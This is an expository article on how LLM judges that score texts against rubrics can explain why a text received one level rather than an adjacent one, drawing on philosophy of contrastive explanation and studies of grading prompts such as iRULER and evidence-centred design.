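# Explaining an LLM judge's score: why this rubric level and why not the next one

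## LLM judges, rubrics and the questions why and why not

Suppose an online grading tool gives a student's essay 3 out of 4 for organization, and the student asks why it did not get 4. The tool runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to an instruction. The same model can write an answer within seconds, but it is harder to tell whether the answer is any good. A plausible answer such as "The essay has a clear structure and a logical flow" fits a 4 as well as a 3, so it does not tell the student what kept the essay from the higher mark.

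### What an LLM judge takes in and returns

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score or compare texts written by people or other models. It receives the text, instructions on how to score it, and usually the task that the text responds to. Here the instructions include a rubric. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) uses "rubric" as teachers do, to mean a table that lists the criteria for a piece of work and describes what the work looks like at each level of quality.

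A criterion is one aspect of quality that the rubric scores separately, such as organization or use of evidence. Each criterion has an ordered set of levels, and each level has a level descriptor, the sentence or two that say what a text at that level is like. For the student's essay, the part of the rubric on organization might read:

| Level | Level descriptor |
|---|---|
| 4 | Paragraphs follow a clear order, and a transition links each one to the paragraph before it. |
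| 3 | Paragraphs follow a clear order, but some transitions are missing or abrupt. |
| 2 | The order of some paragraphs is hard to follow. |
| 1 | The essay has no recognizable order. |

The judge returns one level for each criterion, often with a short reason. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source scoring framework that requires a reason of one or two sentences, citing evidence, for every verdict. The framework also sends the model a separate request for each criterion, because a model that scores several at once tends to conflate them.

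An ordinary program can then combine the levels into a total. In an example from Bai and colleagues, four criteria have weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25, and each is scored on a five-level scale. A text at levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 gets a weighted sum of 280, which is divided by 5 to give 56 out of 100. Anyone can check this arithmetic, so explaining the 56 means explaining the four levels. One more level on the criterion with weight 30 would have added 6 points.

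Some LLM judges don't assign levels but pick the better of two essays. An explanation of that choice only has to identify a difference between two existing essays. The student's question is about a single essay and a level it did not reach, so findings about how well models explain their comparisons apply only partly to rubric levels.

### Fact, foil and the difference between them

The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from a similar causal view. Every event has far too much causal history to give in full, though. The 3 for organization may depend on the missing transitions, but it also depends on the wording of the instruction, the texts the model learned from, and the student's having written an essay at all.

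The contrast in the question narrows this down. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. In an example from Khalifa, another philosopher, the explanation of why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is very different from the explanation of why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology. The event that happened is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil. A contrastive explanation explains why the fact occurred rather than the foil.

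People who ask why seldom state the foil, the alternative they have in mind. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. That explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all. Besch and Gerstenberg retell the story in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* and report an experiment on how listeners infer the foil. About 200 participants read 15 short scenarios about everyday acts such as opening a window. One group picked the foil that a questioner had in mind, and the other groups judged what could happen next, what was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated best with the chosen foils, at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next.

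Language models varied on the same task. GPT-5.2 picked the most common human foil in 10 of the 15 scenarios and Llama-3.1-70B in 12, while two much smaller models did so in 6 and 5. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people who ask a chatbot why questions may have to state the foil. Their scenarios did not involve grades, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a judge would misread a student's question, but a student who types only "why 3?" also leaves the foil unstated.

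Philosophers disagree about what an answer to a contrastive question must contain. One could explain why an essay got a 3 and add that an essay with a 3 cannot also have a 4. Lipton calls this the exclusion model and rejects it because whatever explained the 3 would then explain equally well why the essay did not get a 4, a 2 or any other score.

Lewis asked for a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. His example was his own trip to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. The invitation from Monash explains the choice, but his wish to be among friends does not, because he had friends in both places. Lipton objected that if Oxford had invited Lewis as well, the Monash invitation would still satisfy Lewis's condition but would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton therefore requires an actual difference, a cause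 of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil.

By this standard, "the paragraphs follow a clear order" doesn't answer the student's question, because the same is true of a level 4 essay. "Nothing connects the third paragraph to the second" answers it only if that gap actually lowered the score.

Lipton conceded that his account works smoothly only when comparing two actual cases. With a single essay, the student is asking how it would have been different had it received a 4, and that question has endless possible answers. He argued that a specific foil limits the alternatives, as "lost to Christie" is narrower than "did not win", and holds fixed whatever the fact and the foil have in common. In the student's case, the level 4 descriptor limits what counts as having done better, and the clear order of paragraphs is no longer part of the question because both descriptors require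 it.

He also left open the problem of several differences at once. An essay can miss level 4 because of both a weak transition and a misplaced conclusion, and a student who fixes only the fault cited in the explanation may well get another 3.

### Why, why not, how to and what if

The human-computer interaction researchers Brian Lim and Anind Dey brought questions of this kind into the study of intelligent systems. They worked on context-aware applications, which adjust their behaviour to a user's situation, and sorted users' questions into types so that software could answer each type automatically. Their toolkit covers eight types, four of which matter most for explaining a rubric score.

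Users ask a why question, such as "Why is this a 3?", to learn the reasons for what the system did. A why-not question, such as "Why is this not a 4?", states the alternative explicitly. In a how-to question, the user names a desired result and asks what change would produce it, such as what to rewrite so that the essay gets a 4. In a what-if question, the user names a change and asks for the result, such as the score without the second paragraph. In a 2009 experiment, Lim, Dey and Avrahami found that these types differ in how much they help people understand a system. Bai and colleagues built iRULER around why, why-not and how-to questions.

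Why and why-not questions concern the essay as it stands. The other two concern altered versions of it, which researchers call counterfactuals. The two groups overlap, because a counterfactual can also answer a contrastive question. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence—Driven Symptom Checker Apps* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that reads mammograms. One could explain why it diagnosed a tumour rather than no tumour by saying that it would not have done so if certain pixels had not been white. For the essay, the equivalent explanation would be that the score would have been 4 with a transition before the third paragraph. The student can test this claim about the judge by adding the transition and having the essay scored again.

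Rubric scores suit "why" and "why not" questions better than most outputs of intelligent systems do, largely because there are few foils, the alternatives the person asking might have expected. In a smart home, a resident who is puzzled that the air conditioning came on may have expected the fan to start, or nothing to happen, and the system has to guess which. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024) describes a procedure that picks the foil by ranking every rule on how closely its conditions resemble those of the rule that fired, whether the resident wrote it, how often it fires and how often the system has explained it before. A criterion with four levels leaves only three possible foils, so a program can show them all and let the student choose.

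Because the levels are ordered, some foils matter more than others. A student who gets a 3 will usually want to know why it wasn't a 4. The judge's errors are another reason to focus on adjacent levels. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash score 100 synthetic chatbot conversations on four criteria with ordered levels. Depending on the criterion, it matched the reference level in 38 to 58% of cases and came within one level in 85 to 93%, so most of its errors were by a single level. Chatbot replies are not essays, and the size of such errors will vary with the judge and the rubric, but where this pattern holds, an explanation most needs to rule out the adjacent levels.

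Finally, the rubric describes the alternatives in words before anyone asks about them. According to the weblog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* on Evolving Thoughts, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen divided a why question into a topic, a set of contrasts and a relevance relation that excludes answers of the wrong kind. A rubric supplies all three. The topic is the essay's score of 3, the contrasts are the other levels, and the criterion determines which reasons are relevant, so no number of spelling mistakes can explain a 3 in organization. The question is still only as precise as the rubric's wording, because the student and the judge can read a phrase such as "some transitions" differently.

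### Faithful, plausible and correct

A faithful explanation names what actually caused the score. A plausible explanation convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Both properties are separate from the score's correctness, which is usually measured against the level a careful human grader would choose.

Suppose the student's essay has weak transitions, but the judge gave it a 3 because it is very short, and would have given a 4 to a longer essay with equally weak transitions. An explanation that blames the transitions is then plausible but unfaithful. The score may still be correct, since a teacher who applied the descriptors would give a 3 for those transitions. "The essay is too short" would be faithful, but few teachers would accept it as a comment on organization. In a different essay, the judge might mistake a one-sentence paragraph that connects two halves of the argument for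 a stray fragment, and give the essay a 3 because of it. An explanation that cites the supposed fragment is faithful and may convince a reader who doesn't reread the essay, but the essay deserved a 4.

Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful cause the most concern, because language models are best at writing fluent prose. Bai and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons can be after-the-fact justifications that sound right but don't match what drove the decision, even when the model writes them before giving the score. Rao and Callison-Burch require a reason for every verdict, but they call such reasons post-hoc rationalizations and no replacement for human review.

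### Who needs the explanation

To improve an essay, a student needs to know why it scored a 3 rather than the next level up. Lipton gives the example of a driver whose car belches black smoke. A complete account of what causes the smoke would include many things the engine needs to run, and a driver who removed one of them might stop the engine from working. An account of why the car smokes rather than running normally is far more likely to identify the faulty part. Similarly, a student who learns everything that contributed to the 3 could easily cut a paragraph the essay needs.

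Other people rely on the grade without rewriting the essay, such as a teacher who enters it in a record or a company that uses a judge's scores to choose between two chatbots. They have to decide whether to accept the grade, and if 3 is the pass mark, their foil is 2. In their literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) argue that such decision makers need to understand how a system works and what mistakes it can make. A merely plausible explanation can harm them by making a wrong level easier to accept. The provider of the explanation may not mind that. Woodcock and colleagues point out that explainer and recipient often have different goals. For example, a symptom-checking app gives explanations so that patients will trust it enough to follow its advice, while the patients want to know what is causing their symptoms.

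The judge's maintainer writes the instruction, chooses the model and revises the rubric. The maintainer's foil is often the level a human grader gave, such as a teacher's 4 when the judge returned a 3. Rao and Callison-Burch keep each judge's reasons when several judges score the same text, so that reviewers can inspect the disagreements. Faithfulness matters most to the maintainer, even if it makes the explanation less plausible. "The essay is too short" is a poor explanation to give a student for an organization score, but if length did produce the 3, it shows the maintainer a fault in the judge.

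## What separates one rubric level from the next

To fully justify giving a student's essay a 3 for organization, a judge has to rule out levels 1, 2 and 4, though it doesn't always need a separate argument for each. How many arguments it needs depends on how the rubric uses its descriptors to assign a level. In a cumulative rubric, each level keeps the requirements of the levels below it and adds new ones. In a best-fit rubric, the judge compares the essay with every descriptor and picks the closest match. The same essay can get different levels under the two rules, so the student can't fully check the explanation without knowing which one applies.

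### Cumulative rubrics

Let R1 stand for the requirements of level 1, R2 for the requirements that level 2 adds, and so on. A text reaches level k if it meets every requirement in R1 to Rk, and its score is the highest level it reaches. The descriptors for organization need some rewriting to fit this form, because the one for level 3 mentions a fault, missing or abrupt transitions, that a level 4 essay doesn't have. As requirements they become:

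| Level | Requirement added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | The essay has a recognizable order. |
| 3 | The order is clear throughout. |
| 4 | A transition links each paragraph to the one before it. |

An essay scores 3 if it meets every requirement in R1 to R3 and fails at least one in R4. That failure rules out level 4. On a longer scale it would also rule out levels 5 and 6, because both include R4, and no level 6 merit could make up for the missing transition. Meeting R1 to R3 rules out levels 1 and 2, because the score is the highest level the essay reaches. So an explanation that compares the 3 with a 4 and with a 2 covers every other level.

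When a judge places an essay at level 3, ruling out level 4 takes less evidence than ruling out level 2. A single missing transition rules out level 4, and the judge can point to where it should be. To rule out level 2, the judge has to show that the essay's order is clear throughout, which no single quotation can do. The judge can only describe the order and leave the reader to look for exceptions. A full check also covers the requirements for lower levels, because an essay that failed the requirement for level 2 would stay at level 1 however good its transitions were.

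One unmet requirement is enough to explain why an essay did not score a 4, but it may not be enough to show the student how to get a 4, because the essay may fail several requirements at once. An explanation of how to improve should therefore list every unmet requirement in R4, and also those in R5 if the student is aiming for a 5.

The smart-home software of Herbold and colleagues uses a similar pattern when something a resident expected did not happen. It names the unmet condition of the rule the resident had in mind, for example that the fan did not start because the room was not warm enough. One unmet condition is enough because the rule requires all its conditions to be met. But if a rubric accepts either a transition or a repeated key term as a link between paragraphs, the explanation has to show that both are absent.

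To explain why one action happened instead of another, their software uses a weaker pattern that gives only the conditions of the rule that fired. In one of their examples, the air conditioning starts if the room is above 25°C, it is a summer month and someone is in the room, while the fan's rule requires only the heat and the person. Those three conditions explain why the air conditioning came on but not why the fan stayed off, because they also satisfy the fan's rule. An explanation of a score of 3 has the same gap if it lists only the essay's merits.

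### Best-fit rubrics

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges grade essays from a mock Thai bar exam and told them to choose the tier (level) that "best fits" the answer. A judge that follows such an instruction estimates how well each level's descriptor matches the text and returns the level that matches best.

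Comparisons with the adjacent levels can then support the wrong level. The fits below are invented for illustration and range from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match).

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Level 4 fits best, but level 2 fits better than either of its neighbors, levels 1 and 3. A judge could therefore wrongly return a 2 and support it with two true comparisons. A judge that correctly returned a 4 could still mislead the student by comparing it only with level 3. Level 4 leads level 3 by 0.4, which suggests a clear decision, but it leads level 2 by only 0.1.

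When a descriptor combines two features, an essay can partly match the levels above and below it without matching that level at all. In the rubric for organization, the levels describe both the order of the paragraphs and the transitions between them. An essay with a transition at the start of every paragraph but two paragraphs in a confusing order matches level 2 on order and level 4 on transitions. It matches level 3 on neither, because level 3 describes a clear order with missing transitions. A cumulative rubric would give this essay a 2, since level 3 requires a clear order. A best-fit judge could return a 2 or a 4, depending on how much weight it gives each feature.

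Comparing adjacent levels is enough to identify the best fit when the fits rise to a single peak and then fall, as in the constructed series 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4. Any level other than the peak has a neighbour, on the side nearer the peak, that fits at least as well, so only the peak can fit better than both of its neighbours.

The chosen level must fit better than its neighbours, and a tie is not enough. If levels 1 to 4 have fits of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, level 2 fits better than level 1 and ties with level 3, but level 4 fits best.

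Fit is most likely to have a single peak when the levels describe increasing amounts of one thing, such as the number of missing transitions. An essay with two missing transitions fits "one to three missing" best, and it fits the other levels less well the further they are from that one. A second peak is more likely when descriptors combine several features. The judge can check for one by estimating how well every level fits, perhaps using the probability that the model assigns to each level as a stand-in. Since this check already compares all the levels, limiting the explanation to the neighbouring levels gives the student less to read but doesn't reduce the judge's work.

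If a farther level comes close, the explanation has to name it and rule it out. Logically, a comparison with the second-best level would be enough, because every other level fits worse, but the student would have to take that ranking on trust. On a four-level scale, the simplest solution is to rule out all three alternatives. For a level in the middle of the scale, this adds only one comparison to the two with adjacent levels.

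### Descriptors without a threshold

Both rules assume that a reader can tell whether a text meets a descriptor. The grammar scale of ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, shows how hard this can be:

| Level | Level descriptor for grammar |
|---|---|
| 5 | Command of grammar and usage with few or no errors |
| 4 | Minimal errors in grammar and usage |
| 3 | Some errors in grammar and usage |
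| 2 | Many errors in grammar and usage |
| 1 | Errors in grammar and usage throughout |

Suppose a judge finds 12 errors in a 400-word essay. A list of all 12 supports "some errors" and "many errors" equally well, and a lenient reader might even call 12 errors minimal for a learner. At the top of the scale, it is unclear whether "few" errors are fewer than "minimal" ones. Listing the errors shows that they exist, but it can't show where level 3 ends and level 2 begins.

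The rubric has to define the boundary between adjacent levels, either with a threshold, such as errors in more than a third of the sentences, or with sample essays at each level. Bai and colleagues include a criterion called Level Distinction in their rubric for judging rubrics. A threshold based on a simple count treats a missing article like an error that makes a sentence unreadable, but the judge and the student can both check it.

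Some evidence suggests that automatic judges have trouble with this scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared four automatic judges with two trained human raters on 258 ELLIPSE essays. Three judges were LLMs, and the fourth, Jev, was a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no explanation. All four received the level descriptors but no sample essays. On grammar, the judges matched the raters' combined level on 0.4% to 19.0% of the essays, while the two raters matched each other on 50.4%. On average, the judges placed essays one to two levels too low.

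The LLM judges did much better on cohesion, matching the raters on 35.8 to 44.6% of the essays, while the raters matched each other on 45.3%. The cohesion descriptors name features that a reader can find in the text. Level 4, for example, calls for a range of devices such as reference and transitional words. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters' training taught them how many errors to expect from learners of this age, which the grammar descriptors don't specify.

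Rao and Callison-Burch call this account exploratory, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording because the descriptors for the two criteria also differ in length. The judges' instructions described level 5 as "native-like facility", which may have led them to mark learners down, and LLM graders may penalize small errors more than people do. Another reason to doubt that wording alone explains the scores is that Decider, a classifier from Perplexity, matched the raters on grammar for 40.7% of the essays using the same descriptors. Its published list of training sources doesn't mention ELLIPSE, and Rao and Callison-Burch have no explanation for its success. Even if a model has learned where the raters separate one level from the next, it can't show a student where the rubric states that distinction.

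Both raters gave one essay a 2 for grammar, and all three LLM judges gave it a 1. In its explanation, Google's Gemini matched the errors in nearly every clause to level 1, "errors throughout". That supports level 1 but doesn't rule out level 2, which describes "many" errors, because an essay with an error in nearly every clause also has many errors. Ruling out level 2 would require an upper limit on "many", and the scale doesn't set one.

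### A weak and an adequate explanation

The organization rubric does have a testable boundary between levels 3 and 4, because level 4 requires a transition for each paragraph. Consider a constructed essay of five paragraphs that open as follows:

| Paragraph | Opening sentence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Our school should start at nine instead of eight. |
| 2 | The main reason for a later start is sleep. |
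| 3 | A later start would also make the roads safer. |
| 4 | The district owns only twelve buses. |
| 5 | Despite the bus problem, the board should try the new time for a year. |

A judge gives an essay a 3, and the student asks why it isn't a 4. The essay's third paragraph ends with accident figures. The fourth contains an objection to the proposal, which is that the buses are already in use at nine.

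An example of a weak answer is "The essay is not a 4 because its transitions could be smoother and its ideas could connect better." This criticism is true of nearly every essay, including most that deserve a 4. It cites no rubric requirement and no passage in the essay. A judge could use the same sentence to explain why another essay got a 2 rather than a 3.

An adequate answer would be: "Level 4 requires a transition between each paragraph and the one before it. Paragraph 4 begins with the number of buses, and nothing there or at the end of paragraph 3 connects the buses to road safety or introduces them as an objection. Paragraphs 2, 3 and 5 all have a transition, so this is the only gap. Level 2 does not apply because the order is clear throughout, with a proposal, two benefits, an objection and a recommendation."

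The student can check each of these claims against the essay. Under the cumulative rule, the explanation is complete because the gap rules out level 4 and the clear order rules out levels 1 and 2. The student also learns that the essay meets every other requirement of level 4, so adding one transition should be enough to reach it.

The same answer is not enough under the best-fit rule. Three of the four links are in place, and the original descriptor for level 3 mentions "some transitions" in the plural, so the essay might well match level 4 more closely. The judge would have to explain why one gap outweighs three good links, and the rubric contains nothing it could cite. Under either rule, the answer justifies the level from the text and the rubric, but it doesn't show whether the gap actually lowered the judge's score.

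### The same missing provision, scored 1 and 5.5

Graders of the mock Thai bar exam disagreed about the level even when they named the same defect. The official grading regulation has eight tiers, which combine two questions: whether the candidate's final answer matches the official one, and how good the reasoning is. A grader chooses a tier and then a score within its range. For answers that reach the right conclusion, the tiers are:

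| Tier | Reasoning | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Unusable | 0–1 |
| 5 | Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 |
| 6 | Acceptable | 5–6 |
| 7 | Good | 7–8 |
| 8 | Very good | 9–10 |

The regulation doesn't define these adjectives any further. Graders have to rely on their training and experience to tell acceptable reasoning from good reasoning.

In one question, a company had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it. Two of the former directors then bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The official answer was that the seller could demand the price from the company, because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects outsiders who deal with such directors in good faith. One candidate reached this conclusion without naming the section.

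Three human examiners and three LLM judges graded the answer using the same question, regulation and official answer. Examiner A called the missing section decisive and gave 1.0. Claude 4.6 Opus also wrote that the candidate hadn't cited the section and called it decisive, but put the answer in tier 6 and gave 5.5. Examiner B wrote that the section was implicit but not named, and gave 7.0.

Claude's explanation gives a reason for not choosing tier 7, but it doesn't compare the answer with tier 4. That comparison would have to explain why the reasoning is still usable despite the omission, which Examiner A thought it wasn't. Akarajaradwong and colleagues trace the examiners' dispute to tiers 4 and 7, which aren't adjacent, so an explanation that compared tier 7 only with tiers 6 and 8 would not address Examiner A's objection. The tier numbers are also a poor guide to which levels are close.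 Tier 3, a wrong conclusion with good reasoning, earns 2 to 4 points, more than the 0 to 1 for tier 4.

A single judge could also give different levels to answers with the same defect. GPT-5.4 Pro noted the missing section in this answer and gave it tier 6 and 5.5 points. It also noted that the exception in Section 1023/1 wasn't explicit in another candidate's answer to the same question, but gave that answer tier 7 and 7.0 points. The two answers differed in other ways, and the higher score may have been justified. But the missing section can't explain the difference, because the judge cited it both times.

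The examiners disagreed mostly about three answers to this question. Their agreement on the 15 answers that all three examiners graded was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Without those three answers, it was 0.73. The LLM judges didn't split in the same way. Examiner A gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while 22 of 26 LLM judges gave them an average of at least 5. This small sample suggests that judges can agree on a level even when the rubric's wording doesn't settle it, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that an explanation based on that wording is complete.

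### What tutors' cited passages contribute

Human graders' explanations raise a similar problem. *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026) studies 400 grading records in which 10 expert tutors marked 100 stories by secondary school students. The tutors scored each story on ten criteria, such as Plot, Characters and Accuracy, for a total out of 40. They also wrote comments and highlighted passages as evidence for particular criteria.

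The researchers stored each record as a network that linked the tutor, the essay, the criteria and the highlighted passages. From this they reconstructed a score meant to show how much of the tutor's judgement the cited evidence supported. Each criterion with at least one highlighted passage contributed its mark as a fraction of the maximum, and a criterion with no passage contributed zero. They gave more weight to criteria whose contribution varied more from essay to essay, added the weighted fractions and multiplied the sum by 40. They then removed parts of the network and recalculated the score.

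Removing a whole criterion could change the reconstructed score substantially. The average drop was 33.65% for Description, 23.21% for Theme Depth and 19.52% for Characters, but typically less than 1% for Opening, Ending and Plot. The drop for Accuracy averaged 8.62% but reached 50% for one tutor. Talsania and colleagues report that removing highlighted passages had minimal impact, though they give no figure. They conclude that the passages may serve mainly as after-the-fact justifications. Their term "rubric-level information" refers to whole criteria with their marks, not the quality levels within a criterion.

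Their formula largely produces this contrast by itself. Each passage carries the mark of its criterion, and the formula averages those marks. If a tutor gives a third of the marks for Characters and highlights four passages, each passage counts as 0.33 and the average is 0.33. Deleting one passage leaves the average unchanged. Only deleting all four would change the result, by setting the criterion to zero. The tutors' actual marks also stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment can't show what caused those marks.

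In a separate analysis from the same study, which doesn't depend on that formula, the number of passages a tutor had highlighted for each criterion was used to predict the total score. These counts explained only 16% of the variation in scores. One tutor highlighted four passages for Characters in one essay and gave it a third of the marks, but highlighted a single passage for Theme Depth in another essay and gave it full marks. A student who saw only the highlighted passages couldn't work out either mark.

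## Prompting and training a judge to justify the level it chose

A judge's instructions largely determine whether its explanation rules out the adjacent levels. iRULER, built by Bai and colleagues, requires a separate reason for every level on the scale. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an essay-scoring prompt that requires a comparison with an adjacent level only when the essay is close to the boundary. The prompts also differ in whether the model writes its reasons before or after the score, and this order limits what the reasons can show.

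### iRULER's scoring prompt

iRULER sends OpenAI's GPT-4.1 one request per criterion, so a rubric with four criteria takes four requests. It sets the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, to 0. Each request contains a role (an expert in evaluating this kind of text on this criterion), a description of the writing task, the student's text, the criterion with all its level descriptors, seven numbered instructions and a template for the output. The output is in JSON, a format of labelled fields that other software can read.

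For each level, the output has a "checked" field and a "reason" field. The model compares the text with the descriptors from the highest level to the lowest and sets "checked" to true only for the level that matches best. In that level's "reason" field, it explains why it chose the level over the others, and in each of the other "reason" fields, why it did not choose that level. Each reason starts with an overall evaluation of one or two sentences, followed by a bulleted list of specific points with concrete examples.

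The instruction to pick the closest match makes this a best-fit judge. Comparing only adjacent levels can mislead under a best-fit rule, and iRULER avoids this by giving a reason for every level. But the prompt doesn't require the judge to say how close each rejected level came, so a student who reads why the essay isn't a 4 or a 2 can't tell which of those levels fit better.

Two of the instructions could distort the reasons. One requires the model to grade moderately, giving credit for strengths and avoiding harsh penalties for minor errors. In the essay about school starting times, where one of four transitions is missing, that instruction could determine whether the model gives a 3 or a 4. It isn't part of the rubric, and the model doesn't have to mention it in a reason.

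The other instruction requires examples of how the text failed to meet the criteria for each level the model rejected. This makes sense for levels above the chosen one, but an essay at level 3 is too good for level 2, and a model that looks for shortcomings there may report a fault the essay doesn't have.

### What the user sees

The interface shows the rubric as a table with a row for each criterion and a column for each level. When the user clicks "Get Assessment", iRULER marks the chosen level in each row. Clicking that cell opens the why explanation, and clicking another cell in the row opens the why-not explanation for that level, so users pick the foil themselves. From there, they can also request a revised text meant to reach that level. The model writes all the reasons as part of the scoring request, so a click only reveals existing text.

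The model doesn't produce the overall score. iRULER calculates it from the chosen levels:

Overall score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / L

Here w is the weight of a criterion in percent, s is the level the text received on it, k is the number of criteria and L is the number of levels. The weights add up to 100. This formula produced the 56 out of 100 in the earlier example, which had five levels.

The lowest level is 1, so a text at the bottom of every criterion still gets 100 / L points, which is 20 on a five-level scale and 33 on a three-level scale. A student might read 56 on the five-level scale as a little over half marks, but it is only 45% of the way from the lowest possible score, 20, to the highest, 100. The explanations of the individual levels don't cover this.

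### The order of the level and its reason

A language model writes one token, or small piece of text, at a time. It chooses each token based on the prompt and what it has already written, and it can't change earlier tokens. If a judge gives the level first, the reason it writes afterward can't have influenced that choice, though it may still describe the cause correctly. Writing the reason first allows it to influence the level, but the model may still choose the level on other grounds.

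In iRULER's prompt, "checked" comes before "reason", both in the instructions and in the description of the output format. Suppose the model fills in the fields in that order and starts with the highest level. Its output for the essay on school starting times might then be:

| Order | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 4, checked | False |
| 2 | Level 4, reason | Nothing connects paragraph 4 to paragraph 3. |
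| 3 | Level 3, checked | True |
| 4 | Level 3, reason | The order is clear, but a transition is missing. |
| 5 | Level 2, checked | False |
| 6 | Level 2, reason | No paragraph is hard to follow from the one before. |
| 7 | Level 1, checked | False |
| 8 | Level 1, reason | The essay has a recognizable order. |

The model rejects level 4 before it writes anything about the essay. If it finds while writing the reason that every transition is in place, it can't change "false" to "true" and will probably justify the rejection anyway. That reason can still influence the choice between the remaining levels. For example, a long list of faults in step 2 could make the model more likely to reject level 3 as well. The reasons in steps 4, 6 and 8 have no effect on the score, because the model has already checked a level and may not check another.

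If the output started with level 1 instead, the explanation of why the essay isn't a 4 would come last, after the model had chosen a level. Changing the order of the levels in the template may therefore change both the scores and what the explanations can reveal about them.

### Writing down the evidence before the score

The prompt by Xiong and colleagues puts the score last. They base it on evidence-centred design, a method for developing tests in which designers decide, before writing any questions, what they want to know about students, what in a student's work would count as evidence of it, and which tasks would bring out that evidence.

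Xiong and colleagues use the method to score stories by students in grades 6 to 8. In the grade 6 task, students read a story told by a babysitter who frees a boy stuck between a washing machine and a dryer, and retell it from another character's point of view. The model gives each story a single score from 0 to 4 by picking the rubric level whose description as a whole fits best.

The model returns three fields in a fixed order. The first describes features of the story that the rubric mentions, such as dialogue. The second is a rationale that links this evidence to a level and, if the story is near a boundary, explains why the adjacent level fits less well. The third is the score. Before choosing a score, the model must also check whether something other than writing skill, such as copying or length, could explain the evidence.

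Even in this format, the model can commit to a level well before it reaches the score field. One version of the prompt includes five sample stories, one for each score, each with a completed analysis. All five rationales state the score in their first sentence and then justify it. The evidence field can also reveal the score. For the story that scored 4, it begins by calling the story "a well-developed narrative", the wording of the level 4 descriptor. A model that imitates these samples chooses a level early and then writes much of the explanation to fit it.

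Only one of the five analyses compares a story with an adjacent level. In that story, which gets a 3, the student narrates as the boy and uses plenty of dialogue. According to the analysis, it isn't a 4 because its language is not consistently precise and it has more errors than level 4 allows. None of the analyses explains why a story didn't get a lower score.

Xiong and colleagues tested six prompts on 1,500 stories, 500 from each grade, using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Of the three conventional prompts, one contained only the task and the rubric, another added the five sample stories with their scores, and the third required the model to reason in five steps before scoring. The other three combined these approaches with evidence-centred design. The table shows how closely each prompt's scores agreed with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and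 0 for chance agreement, and penalizes large differences more than small ones.

| Approach | Conventional prompt, grades 6 / 7 / 8 | With evidence-centred design, grades 6 / 7 / 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Task and rubric only | 0.626 / 0.635 / 0.639 | 0.679 / 0.727 / 0.706 |
| Sample stories | 0.700 / 0.691 / 0.710 | 0.814 / 0.845 / 0.886 |
| Reasoning steps | 0.500 / 0.524 / 0.547 | 0.654 / 0.622 / 0.671 |

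Evidence-centred design improved agreement in all nine comparisons. With sample stories, it raised the share of exact matches from 43.2% to 60.4% in grade 6, from 48.6% to 70.8% in grade 7 and from 53.0% to 78.6% in grade 8. The two human raters gave the same score to about 91.4% of stories.

The experiment can't show how much of this gain, if any, comes from comparing adjacent levels, because Xiong and colleagues compared whole prompts. The evidence-centred prompts also explain the task, set expectations for the grade and warn against rewarding length. Their completed analyses of the sample stories may have contributed too. Evidence-centred design raised kappa by 0.114 to 0.176 when the prompts included sample stories, and by 0.053 to 0.092 when they contained only the task and rubric. The conventional prompt used the same five stories but gave only their scores, so the model had to infer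 why each story had earned its score.

Agreement with the human raters was lower when the prompt included reasoning steps before the score than when it gave only the task and rubric. This was true in every grade, with or without evidence-centred design. With the conventional version of the reasoning prompt, the model gave about 59% of stories a 2, while the human raters gave that score to 20%. The steps in that prompt cover clarity, development, organization and language in general terms, and don't require the model to match the story to a level descriptor. Most stories have some strengths and some weaknesses, so such a general analysis may make a middle score look reasonable for almost any of them.

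GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a separate text before starting its answer. It may choose a score there, so the order of the fields in the answer isn't necessarily the order in which it worked them out. GPT-4.1, the model behind iRULER, answers without writing such a text first.

### How asking for a reason changes the verdict

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested the effect of order more directly. Their LLM judges returned "true" or "false" for whether an answer to a medical or scientific question met a given criterion. Some wrote a critique before this verdict, some wrote one after it, and some gave only the verdict.

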